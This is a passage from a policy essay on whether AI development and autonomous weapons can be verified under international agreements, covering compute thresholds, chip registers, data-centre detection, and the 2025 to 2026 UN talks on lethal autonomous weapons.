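The H100, an Nvidia chip for data centres, gives an idea of the equipment this requires. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives its speed as 990 trillion operations a second at a standard level of precision. Chips are idle much of the time while data reaches them. If 40 per cent of those operations are useful, one chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then take one chip about 29,000 days,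 or roughly 290 chips 100 days. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need 2,900 chips for the same time.

If chips use faster, less precise arithmetic and are busy half the time, as Scher and colleagues assume, 100 of them can finish the smaller run in 117 days. An inspector who has counted a state's chips can therefore estimate what they could train only to within a factor of two or three.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the chips would cost about $9 million for the smaller run and about $90 million for the larger one, excluding buildings and staff. Each chip draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. The larger run's 2,900 chips would need two megawatts, and a site with several hundred thousand chips would need hundreds of megawatts, plus more for cooling. A site that size needs substations and transmission lines, which satellites can photograph.

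The chips also come from very few places. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the advanced processors in them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories produce all the main processors, but said this was hard to check. China is building its own supply chain, so the number of factories may grow.

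McGinnis's garage premise is false for the most powerful models, because nobody can make the chips in a garage or power enough of them there. His point about colleges is more accurate. The 290 chips needed for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP draw about 200 kilowatts and would fit in an ordinary building, and a rich university could afford them.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for using these facts in a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, where Shulman worked. Scher and colleagues wrote it to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at all mental work, because they fear it would kill everyone. Their agreement tries to halt progress in general-purpose AI, perhaps for decades. A weapons treaty could borrow its methods, even though the agreement is not about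 weapons.

The draft limits the size of training runs. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each limit at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

| Activity | Limit | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training any model | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor it | A week to two years |
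| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology | More than two years |
| Further training of a model that already exists | Above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden | More than ten weeks |

The largest group of chips anyone could keep outside a monitored building is sixteen H100s. In his talk, Scher put this limit at eight.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so their draft limits the number of operations used in training, which is easier to measure. They call these limits guesses and deliberately set them low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train, so the draft would have forbidden it.

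The United States and China would run the agreement together, and each could veto changes to it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither country is close to accepting this. The goal has some public support. In the version for a 2026 conference, they report that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

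### Registering chips and locating data centres

States could start with a register of chips. The draft gives each country 120 days to declare every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s and to put it in a monitored building. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist, and the country updates it at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires two weeks' notice and permission. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, because an owner could otherwise report chips as scrap and keep them. Companies would still own their chips and could use them remotely.

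None of this needs new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier report from the same institute, estimates that a register and physical counts of the chips would each take less than a year to set up. It estimates that joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre would take less than two years.

Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply, which shows roughly how far away the chip is. Scher and Thiergart thought this method was two to four years off. The main difficulty, as with attestation, is stopping the owner from extracting the chip's secret key and letting another chip answer in its place.

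A register would omit any data centre that nobody declared, so other governments would look for undeclared sites. Larger sites would be easier to find. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about a site with 1,000, and think finding one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

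By these estimates, a thousand H100s could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two to four weeks, and 290 could do it in about three months. This is a weakness in the draft agreement, because that many chips would fit inside a building that outsiders might never find.

Large data centres may also be easier to hide than their size suggests. Infrared cameras can detect the heat from thousands of chips, but Wasil and colleagues point out that a state could put a data centre underground, pump the heat into a lake, or build it inside a power station, where heavy electrical equipment would not look unusual. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to any site with unusually high power use, including every aluminium smelter.

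Scher and Thiergart doubted that such searches could be the main safeguard. They thought searches might find data centres with more than 50,000 chips, but preferred to track each chip from the factory, because several small hidden sites could increasingly work together as one. Tracking is fairly easy for new chips, because fewer than 20 facilities made the most advanced ones in 2024. It is much harder for the millions already in use, which nobody had tracked centrally.

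### What the declared chips are computing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. In one approach, similar to an audit, the owner logs everything the chips do, and inspectors confirm enough of the log to show that too little chip time remains for a violation.

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 H100s. In 100 days they provide 100,000 chip-days of work, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000. If inspectors can confirm that 72 per cent of the work was legal, the remaining 28,000 chip-days are too few for a forbidden run. The share they must confirm rises with the size of the data centre, and with 10,000 chips it is more than 97 per cent. Inspectors also have to do this calculation for the whole country, since a state could split a run between several data centres.

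Inspectors could confirm an entry in the log by repeating part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and comparing the results. They would need the owner's code and the model's weights, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. There is not yet a computer that rival governments both trust with such secrets.

Another method would limit how quickly groups of chips can exchange data. When many chips train a model together, they constantly send one another large corrections to its weights. Chips that only run a finished model send much less, often just text. Engineers could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer customers' questions but could not efficiently work together on one big training run.

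Scher and Thiergart found this method especially promising because it needs no new chips and no access to code. But 128 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on their own in three to eight months, so the draft agreement would need smaller groups of chips. Researchers are also getting better at training over slow connections. The draft would ban research into training methods that work outside monitored buildings, partly to protect verification methods like this one.

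Baker and colleagues combine such methods into six layers of verification. They designed these for rules on using thousands of chips over several months, and think each could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. A state that defeated one layer would still have to defeat the others. The table also includes Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimates where they considered a similar device.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
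|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Each chip records traces of its activity for confidential analysis | About three to five years; owners might have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined intercept the data passing between chips | Less than two years to design and test one version, then time to install it |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use, for example, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | Technical problems remain; no estimate in years |
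| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations privately | Little preparation needed |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Little preparation needed |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | States already do this |

The estimates in years may be optimistic. Scher and colleagues looked again in 2025, found no significant progress on security features in chips, and still thought these would take two to five years. Scher and Thiergart note that an owner could fool sensors by running training, say, 20 per cent more slowly to disguise it as ordinary use, and a government trying to win a race would gladly accept the delay.

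Until the technical layers are ready, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the draft would require the owner to switch them off. This is technically workable, because anyone can check that a chip has no power, but it would be enormously expensive for companies that sell AI services.

### Looking for undeclared facilities

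The three layers that need little preparation all depend on people. They also offer the best chance of finding a small undeclared data centre, because people have to buy the chips, install the cooling and write the code, and any of them might reveal it.

Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one will report it is 87 per cent. If only 20 know, it is 18 per cent. A state can reduce the risk of exposure by keeping the project small or choosing loyal staff. In an authoritarian country, the chance per person may be far below 1 per cent.

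Governments could make whistleblowing more likely by offering rewards. Wasil and colleagues describe an American programme that gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three people who had reported the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after it paid a $415 million settlement. The draft agreement adds asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Rewards and asylum don't help someone who cannot reach an inspector, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews in person.

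Interviews could also reveal inconsistencies between coworkers' stories. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors might help, but warn that governments could abuse them.

Buying and importing chips leaves records too. A sudden rise in a country's imports, far beyond what its declared data centres need, would suggest a hidden data centre. But a careful government would buy through shell companies, use older chips or make its own to avoid detection.

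If these clues pointed to a particular building, the draft agreement would allow a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 inspections a year in each country. But the executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would still learn something from the refusal and could keep using its own intelligence.

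Scher doubts that this part of the plan would work. He worries that both governments might see the inspectors coming, "siphon a bit off to the side" and start secret projects with some of their best scientists. He also said that verifying the location of small data centres looked hard.

### Falling compute needs

Even perfect counting would become less useful over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate, based on past language models, that the number of operations needed falls threefold each year. At that rate it would fall 81-fold in four years, so a hundredfold safety margin would last slightly longer than that.

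Anyone may keep up to 16 chips without monitoring. Today, 16 chips would need about two years to train a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP. If the trend continued, they could train an equally capable model in eight months after one year of progress, 81 days after two and nine days after four. By then, the training run would be only slightly above the level at which it needs approval.

The amount of computation AI needs may also fall suddenly. Scher and colleagues report that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at once. A completely different way of building AI might need few or no specialised chips.

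Lowering the thresholds each year would solve the problem in theory. The draft lets the head of its technical body lower them immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous, after which the executive council has to agree. But the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would also have to fall threefold a year to keep the same level of protection. After three years it would be less than one chip, so inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

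Scher and colleagues mainly propose banning research that makes training cheaper, along with research into better AI chips. They admit that such bans are normally a bad idea. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Inspectors could follow that many people, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. A few of those people working on a new method with ordinary computers could easily escape notice.

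McGinnis pointed out that nobody can easily predict which discoveries will matter, and this is a strong objection to the research ban. Scher calls the ban "a question mark" and adds that tracking human researchers will no longer be enough if AI systems come to do most AI research themselves.

The threefold yearly fall is a historical average, and the decline may slow. If it does not, McGinnis's garage premise could gradually become true again for models that now need a large data centre.

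### Open models and smuggled chips

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model without needing the many chips used to train it. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025, and developers had released many of these openly. No treaty can recall the copies, and Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using them.

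The proposed lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP is meant to limit how much further training anyone can give open models. It would prevent large improvements, but 16 unmonitored chips could do that much training in about ten weeks. Smaller adaptations would be legal and, below 10²² FLOP, would need no approval. An army could probably teach an open model its own procedures and vocabulary well within that limit.

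Scher and colleagues also reasoned that a treaty could concentrate on training because the models available in August 2025 did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Models have improved considerably since then. If a dangerous one already exists, inspectors have to find out what people are using it for, which the researchers expect to be much harder than detecting the training of a new one. They respond that governments should act soon, before more such models exist.

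Smuggling also makes the count of chips less reliable. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China despite American export controls. With a range that wide, inspectors cannot tell whether all the chips are on the register. Even if only 1 per cent of the lower figure stayed hidden, those 1,000 chips could complete a forbidden run within a month.

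The proposed remedies for smuggling are mostly police work. Investigators would compare manufacturers' sales records with the register, watch repair shops and black markets, and pose as buyers or sellers. If smuggling continued, states could stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues prefer to avoid that because the chips have many valuable uses.

Chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, so the problem of smuggled chips shrinks over time if inspectors watch the factories that make replacements. Scher and colleagues do not rely on this decline. They argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if these are a small share of the total.

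### Which weapons the chips would reveal

All these difficulties concern models that need at least hundreds of chips to train, but most of the software that worries the diplomats in Geneva needs far fewer.

Suppose the hypothetical government wants its 400 drones to recognise vehicles. As a rough assumption, a large image detector does about 1.65 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process one picture. Training takes about three times as much per picture, because the computer also has to work out how to correct the network. If the engineers have 118,000 pictures and go through them 300 times, the total is

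1.65 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 118,000 × 300 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A single H100 could complete this run in half a day, and the 16 chips that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored could complete it in about 45 minutes. The run is more than 500 times too small to need approval and more than 50,000 times too small to be forbidden.

The exact inputs hardly matter. If the army used a hundred times as many pictures, the total would still be less than a fifth of the level that requires approval, and 16 chips would finish in just over three days.

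A treaty could set a threshold of 10¹⁹ FLOP to catch such runs, but one H100 chip can do that much computation in seven hours. Inspectors would have to monitor everyone who trains software for factory cameras, medical scans or self-driving cars, and they still could not tell which software would end up in a drone. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, say their definition of AI should not cover "obviously-safe" programs, and give image recognition as an example. That exclusion makes sense in an agreement about superintelligence, but drones use image recognition to choose targets such as lorries.

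Chip monitoring would reveal almost nothing about autonomous drones and loitering munitions, and even less about a gun like Phalanx, which entered service decades before the H100 chip existed. A ban on developing such weapons would have to rely instead on evidence of field trials, factories and military training.

Monitoring chips and data centres could cover weapons that depend on a new and very large model. The clearest examples are models that can break into computer networks. Armed forces might also train large models to plan operations or to analyse intelligence and propose targets. Other states would have a fair chance of noticing a project that used 10,000 chips or more, and some chance of noticing a smaller one.

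Monitoring chips and data centres could reveal a large training run, but that would not prove that anyone was building a weapon. This would matter less under the draft agreement, because any run above the limit is a violation unless the agreement's technical body has approved an exception, for example for self-driving vehicles. If a treaty allowed large civilian models but banned military ones, inspectors would need to examine the model, its training data and its code. Baker and colleagues include limits on military AI among the rules their verification layers could eventually check. They add that someone would still have to decide which technical rule achieves the treaty's purpose. For instance, a test could show that a model is good at finding security flaws, but both attackers and defenders want that skill.

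An army could also avoid training a large model by adapting an open one or using a commercial one that a company had trained legally. Monitoring would then have to cover how people use models, and the methods for that are the least developed.

The premise that AI can be built in a garage has so far been wrong for strong AI, McGinnis's main concern, because the most capable models need vast numbers of chips that only a few companies can make. But it holds for the software in a small drone, which one engineer could train overnight on a single chip.

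## Agreements without inspectors, and what states have accepted

Counting chips would not reveal the targeting software in a small drone, and inspectors would have great trouble finding it before an attack, so a treaty on such drones would have to work largely without inspections. States have signed several treaties with little or no verification, and some have lasted, which counts against McGinnis's assumption that an agreement can work only if the parties can verify it.

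### Why a state might keep a promise nobody checks

Suppose a state could gain at most *g* by using a forbidden weapon, whatever its rivals do, and would suffer harm *c* from a damaged reputation, lost trade and trials of its own officers. If *c* is larger than *g*, the state will hold back even if it suspects its rivals of cheating, so it doesn't need inspectors. If *g* is larger, it will hold back only if others do too, so it has to know what they are doing. A ban without inspectors can work if it raises *c* above *g* for enough states.

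A treaty can discourage violations without inspectors, partly through national law. Members promise to make violations a crime at home, so an officer or arms company that breaks the rule risks prosecution in local courts. Annual reports also help, because journalists and other members can check them. Stigma may matter most, because once most armies treat a weapon as disgraceful, using it embarrasses even a government that never signed.

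For autonomous weapons, Sauer prefers a binding rule on human control to a ban on a category of weapons, because almost any weapon could acquire autonomous functions. Inspectors would have nothing to count under such a rule, since it governs soldiers' conduct.

Before the UN conference of November 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked governments to spend one year negotiating binding prohibitions and controls, but did not ask for inspectors. They wanted the law in place before armies came to depend on the weapons, and warned that widespread deployment could weaken the existing legal protection of civilians.

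One weakness of this approach is that *c* deters nobody unless violations are discovered. A land mine in a field or a soldier blinded by a laser is evidence of a violation, but a drone strike can look the same whether a person or software chose the target. Sealed attack records would therefore matter more to a rule on human control than inspections did to the bans on mines and lasers.

### Blinding lasers

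In October 1995 the members of the CCW adopted a protocol that forbids using laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone. It does not forbid developing or owning them, and it provides for no inspections.

Blinding lasers were close to reaching armies in 1995. A Chinese company was advertising a portable one, and the United States was about to produce one that fitted on a rifle. The Red Cross and human rights groups campaigned against them. In September the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind, and the next month it cancelled the rifle-mounted one. More than 100 states have since joined the protocol, and there is no confirmed case of an army using one of these lasers in war.

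States gave up little by keeping this promise. Armies kept the lasers they most wanted, which measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors, and the protocol exempts blinding that results incidentally from their legitimate use. Armies could also stop enemy soldiers with conventional weapons. With *g* this small, a modest stigma was enough. But the Pentagon had been spending money on the rifle-mounted laser, so it evidently saw some use for the weapon, and the campaign probably made a difference.

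### Land mines

The 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines is a harder test, because armies had used mines in enormous numbers. Members must destroy their stocks within four years, report every year to the UN Secretary-General and make violations a crime. A majority of members can send a fact-finding mission to a country it suspects, but this has never happened. Campaigners publish an annual survey, the *Landmine Monitor*, which has become the main check on what governments report.

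Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Violations have been few, and some came to light without inspectors. In 2013, for example, after mines had injured civilians near the capital, Yemen's government acknowledged a violation from 2011. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

Five states that border Russia have since left the convention banning anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. The Polish and Baltic defence ministers had explained in March 2025 that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Ukraine, which had accepted American mines in 2024, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the convention does not provide for suspension.

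The five governments withdrew because they feared Russia, which had never joined the treaty and was laying mines openly in Ukraine. They did not claim that other members were hiding mines, and perfect inspections of every member would not have changed their decision. The threat from Russia had raised *g*, the value of mines to a country that might have to stop an invasion.

The five also left openly instead of cheating. The convention requires six months' notice, which gave everyone else warning. But a member that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over, so a threatened country has a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

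A similar clause in a treaty on autonomous drones would give less protection. A country that leaves the mine convention still has to buy or make mines, but the hypothetical government with 400 drones could write and test its software in secret and install it on the day its notice expired.

### Whether such bans hold only for weapons that don't matter

A sceptic can say that in both cases states gave up a weapon only while they had little need for it. They hardly needed blinding lasers, and they returned to mines when they needed them again. The wider history of arms control supports this view.

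The sceptic is largely right, but "need" differs from country to country. Portugal lost little by giving up mines, while Finland has more need of them because it shares a land border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia. A ban can therefore hold in most of the world even when some armies value the weapon highly. The mine convention still has more than 160 members, and they have destroyed mines that could otherwise have injured people.

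Stigma has also had some effect on countries outside a treaty. In 2016 the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs stopped making them, partly because of political opposition, although the United States had not joined the 2008 convention against them. But in 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells from its stocks.

Autonomous drones seem closer to mines than to blinding lasers. Sauer considers their perceived military value exceptionally high, and jamming has raised it since he wrote. A narrower ban, on autonomous weapons that target people, would let armies keep those that attack vehicles and radars. States would find this ban easier to keep, but still difficult, because both armies in Ukraine use small drones to hunt individual soldiers. A ban without checks would probably hold among countries that expect no major war and break down first on the borders where the weapons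 would be used most.

### The UN talks and the text of September 2026

UN talks on autonomous weapons began as informal meetings in 2014. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, CCW members set up a formal group of governmental experts in 2016. The group adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, and in 2023 the members asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording left open whether the instrument would be binding.

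The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026 under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. By September 2025 many governments thought it had talked enough, and 42 states made a joint statement, which Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) called a highlight of that month's session. By August 2026, more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).

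Some supporters worried about how much text would be lost to reach consensus. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after many deletions.

Delegates described the result a week later at a preparatory meeting, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of that meeting. The text describes the weapons, confirms that the laws of war apply to them, and requires control and human judgement to ensure that their use complies with those laws. It also covers responsibility and accountability, and lists measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, on the principle that people must be able to understand how it will be used and what effects to expect.

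Much of what the group cut would have helped anyone trying to check compliance:

- **Traceability.** Brazil, Ireland and Norway regretted the loss of language on traceability, which would have supported a duty to keep records of attacks. References to reliability and predictability went too.
- **Legal review after modification.** Many states already have to review whether a new weapon is lawful. Ireland said that the group had removed a requirement to repeat the review after modifying a weapon. Such a rule matters most for software, which armies change constantly.
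- **Changes to the mission.** Norway had wanted a person to authorise any important change to a weapon's mission or targets.

The language on traceability seems to have dropped out of the draft, come back and dropped out again. Brazil told the meeting that every earlier draft had contained it, but Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* shows that some participants were already complaining in January 2026 that previously agreed wording was missing. Ireland said the traceability language was in the draft of 5 June.

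When the chair presented the report, he mentioned no inspections, declarations or compulsory reports. In the transcript, France lists "verification measures" among the contents, but this is probably a mistranslation. The French word *contrôle* can mean either checking or control, and the chair's own list has control and human judgement at the same point. The United States came closest to proposing reporting when it suggested, for the next round of talks, that states voluntarily tell one another how they apply the laws of war to these weapons. India wanted similar exchanges. These would build some confidence, but a government could describe its best practices and leave out the rest.

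The text could affect what armies do even without a way to verify compliance, because it gives military lawyers an agreed requirement to cite when they object to a weapon. But it is not binding, and the ICRC complained that it mostly restates general principles and lacks the specific guidance that people who develop and use the weapons need.

### October and November 2026

In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. According to Anews, 163 states supported it. The General Assembly doesn't need consensus, so no single country could block the resolution, but the Assembly can't oblige anyone to negotiate.

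The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates by video to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on such an instrument. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. It failed because the CCW decides by consensus.

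Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference compromised on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", as its president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will work on an instrument through 2027 and 2028 and recommend its legal form in 2028. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, welcomed a mandate to "begin drafting an instrument", while campaigners called the outcome the lowest common denominator, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

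The mandate goes a little further than the last one, which covered only elements of an instrument. But the same countries can block a binding protocol in 2028 if they still dislike it.

### What the governments wanted, and why

The positions in the table combine what governments said at the September preparatory meeting with reports of what they did in November. The reasons are those the governments gave. India's position is based on a statement by Lex International, a funder of policy work, which named India among the main opponents of negotiations in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

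| Government | Position | Reasons it gave in September |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against new binding rules; wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion | Existing law is sufficient, the weapons could reduce harm, and each state should choose its own form of human control |
| United States | Against a mandate to negotiate binding rules; wanted several more years of expert work | The experts still have to clarify how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons |
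| Israel | Against a mandate to negotiate binding rules; willing to continue talks in the CCW | None beyond saying that the CCW was the right forum and the text did not settle its legal nature |
| India | Against negotiations; wanted more time for deliberation | Rules should not impede research or stigmatise technology, and states face different threats |
| China | For developing rules in the CCW, under a mandate acceptable to everyone | None |
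| About 100 supporters | For negotiating binding rules | More than ten years of discussion is enough, and armies are already using the weapons |

China made a statement of only a few sentences and did not say whether the rules should be legally binding. In 2018 it had told the group that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them, which would let it keep up with its rivals.

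The five governments that stopped short of asking for binding rules mostly made legal arguments at the September meeting, saying that existing law is enough or that its application needs more study. None of them cited verification or openly cited military value. India came closest to citing military value when it referred to different "security realities". Russia spoke of "big advantages", but presented them as a way to reduce the harm that weapons do.

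The opponents' motive is nevertheless more likely to be the weapons' military value. They include some of the countries that invest most in these weapons, and a government that thought existing law was sufficient would lose little by writing it into a protocol. Doubts about verification are easier to find among advisers, such as the American commission that Altmann quotes, than among diplomats. Diplomats may not have reached the subject yet, because a non-binding text contains no obligations to verify. If the talks turn to a binding protocol, some governments will probably raise verification, and it may be hard to tell which of them are sincere.

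The talks in Geneva have stalled before reaching the obstacle that McGinnis thought decisive, because several important military powers do not want a binding treaty.

### Going ahead without the holdouts

One way for supporters to stop waiting for those powers is to use Article 8 of the CCW, which lets any member propose a new protocol. If a majority of the members agree, at least 65, the UN has to convene a conference that any state may attend. Stop Killer Robots counted 66 members as ready to negotiate, which would be just enough, though some of them might not vote to bypass the United States and Russia. Panama called the idea worth exploring. But the conference would have to adopt a protocol the same way states adopted the original convention, by consensus, so the holdouts could attend and perhaps block it.

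A treaty outside the CCW would avoid this. Canada took that course with land mines in 1996, after CCW members agreed only on modest restrictions, and 122 states signed the ban fourteen months later. The General Assembly can also launch negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed country has joined.

Stop Killer Robots is open to any forum and argues that states that still value international law should go ahead even if others refuse. At the September meeting, Singapore called binding rules the "gold standard" but said that a treaty without the states most capable of building the weapons would hardly be effective. Russia warned that moving to another forum would be counterproductive, and India and South Korea also opposed splitting the talks.

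Both sides have a point, because the treaty could serve two purposes. Singapore is right if the aim is to stop an arms race between the great powers, since a treaty without them would not restrain the countries in the race. But a treaty among 100 countries could still do some good if it is meant to protect civilians. Their armies would have to keep a person in control, their companies could not sell forbidden weapons abroad, and their courts could try offenders. The treaty would also put some pressure on countries that refused to join, as the mine and cluster munition bans have.

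The land mine withdrawals show that countries facing a well-armed rival outside the treaty would be the least likely to join and the first to leave. Poland and the Baltic states could hardly renounce autonomous drones while Russia was free to use them, and no amount of inspection among the members would reassure them.

### The United States and China

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did so in a statement after a meeting rather than in a treaty, and the statement provides for no checks. Neither the United States nor China could easily tell whether the other was complying, because software that advises a president leaves no trace visible to satellites.

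The promise may hold anyway, because a government gains little by letting software launch nuclear missiles and risks a catastrophe through error. So *g* is small or negative whatever the other side does. The promise is less secure when software advises on the decision, because a president who has five minutes to act on a computer's warning may approve its recommendation without questioning it.

The agreement of September 2026 is broader and looser. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The agreement sets no limits on weapons, so neither government has anything to verify yet. The channel could still be useful in a crisis. If one side's autonomous weapon attacked a target that nobody had ordered it to attack, that government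 could use the channel to explain the mistake before the other retaliated, though the other would have to decide whether to believe the explanation.
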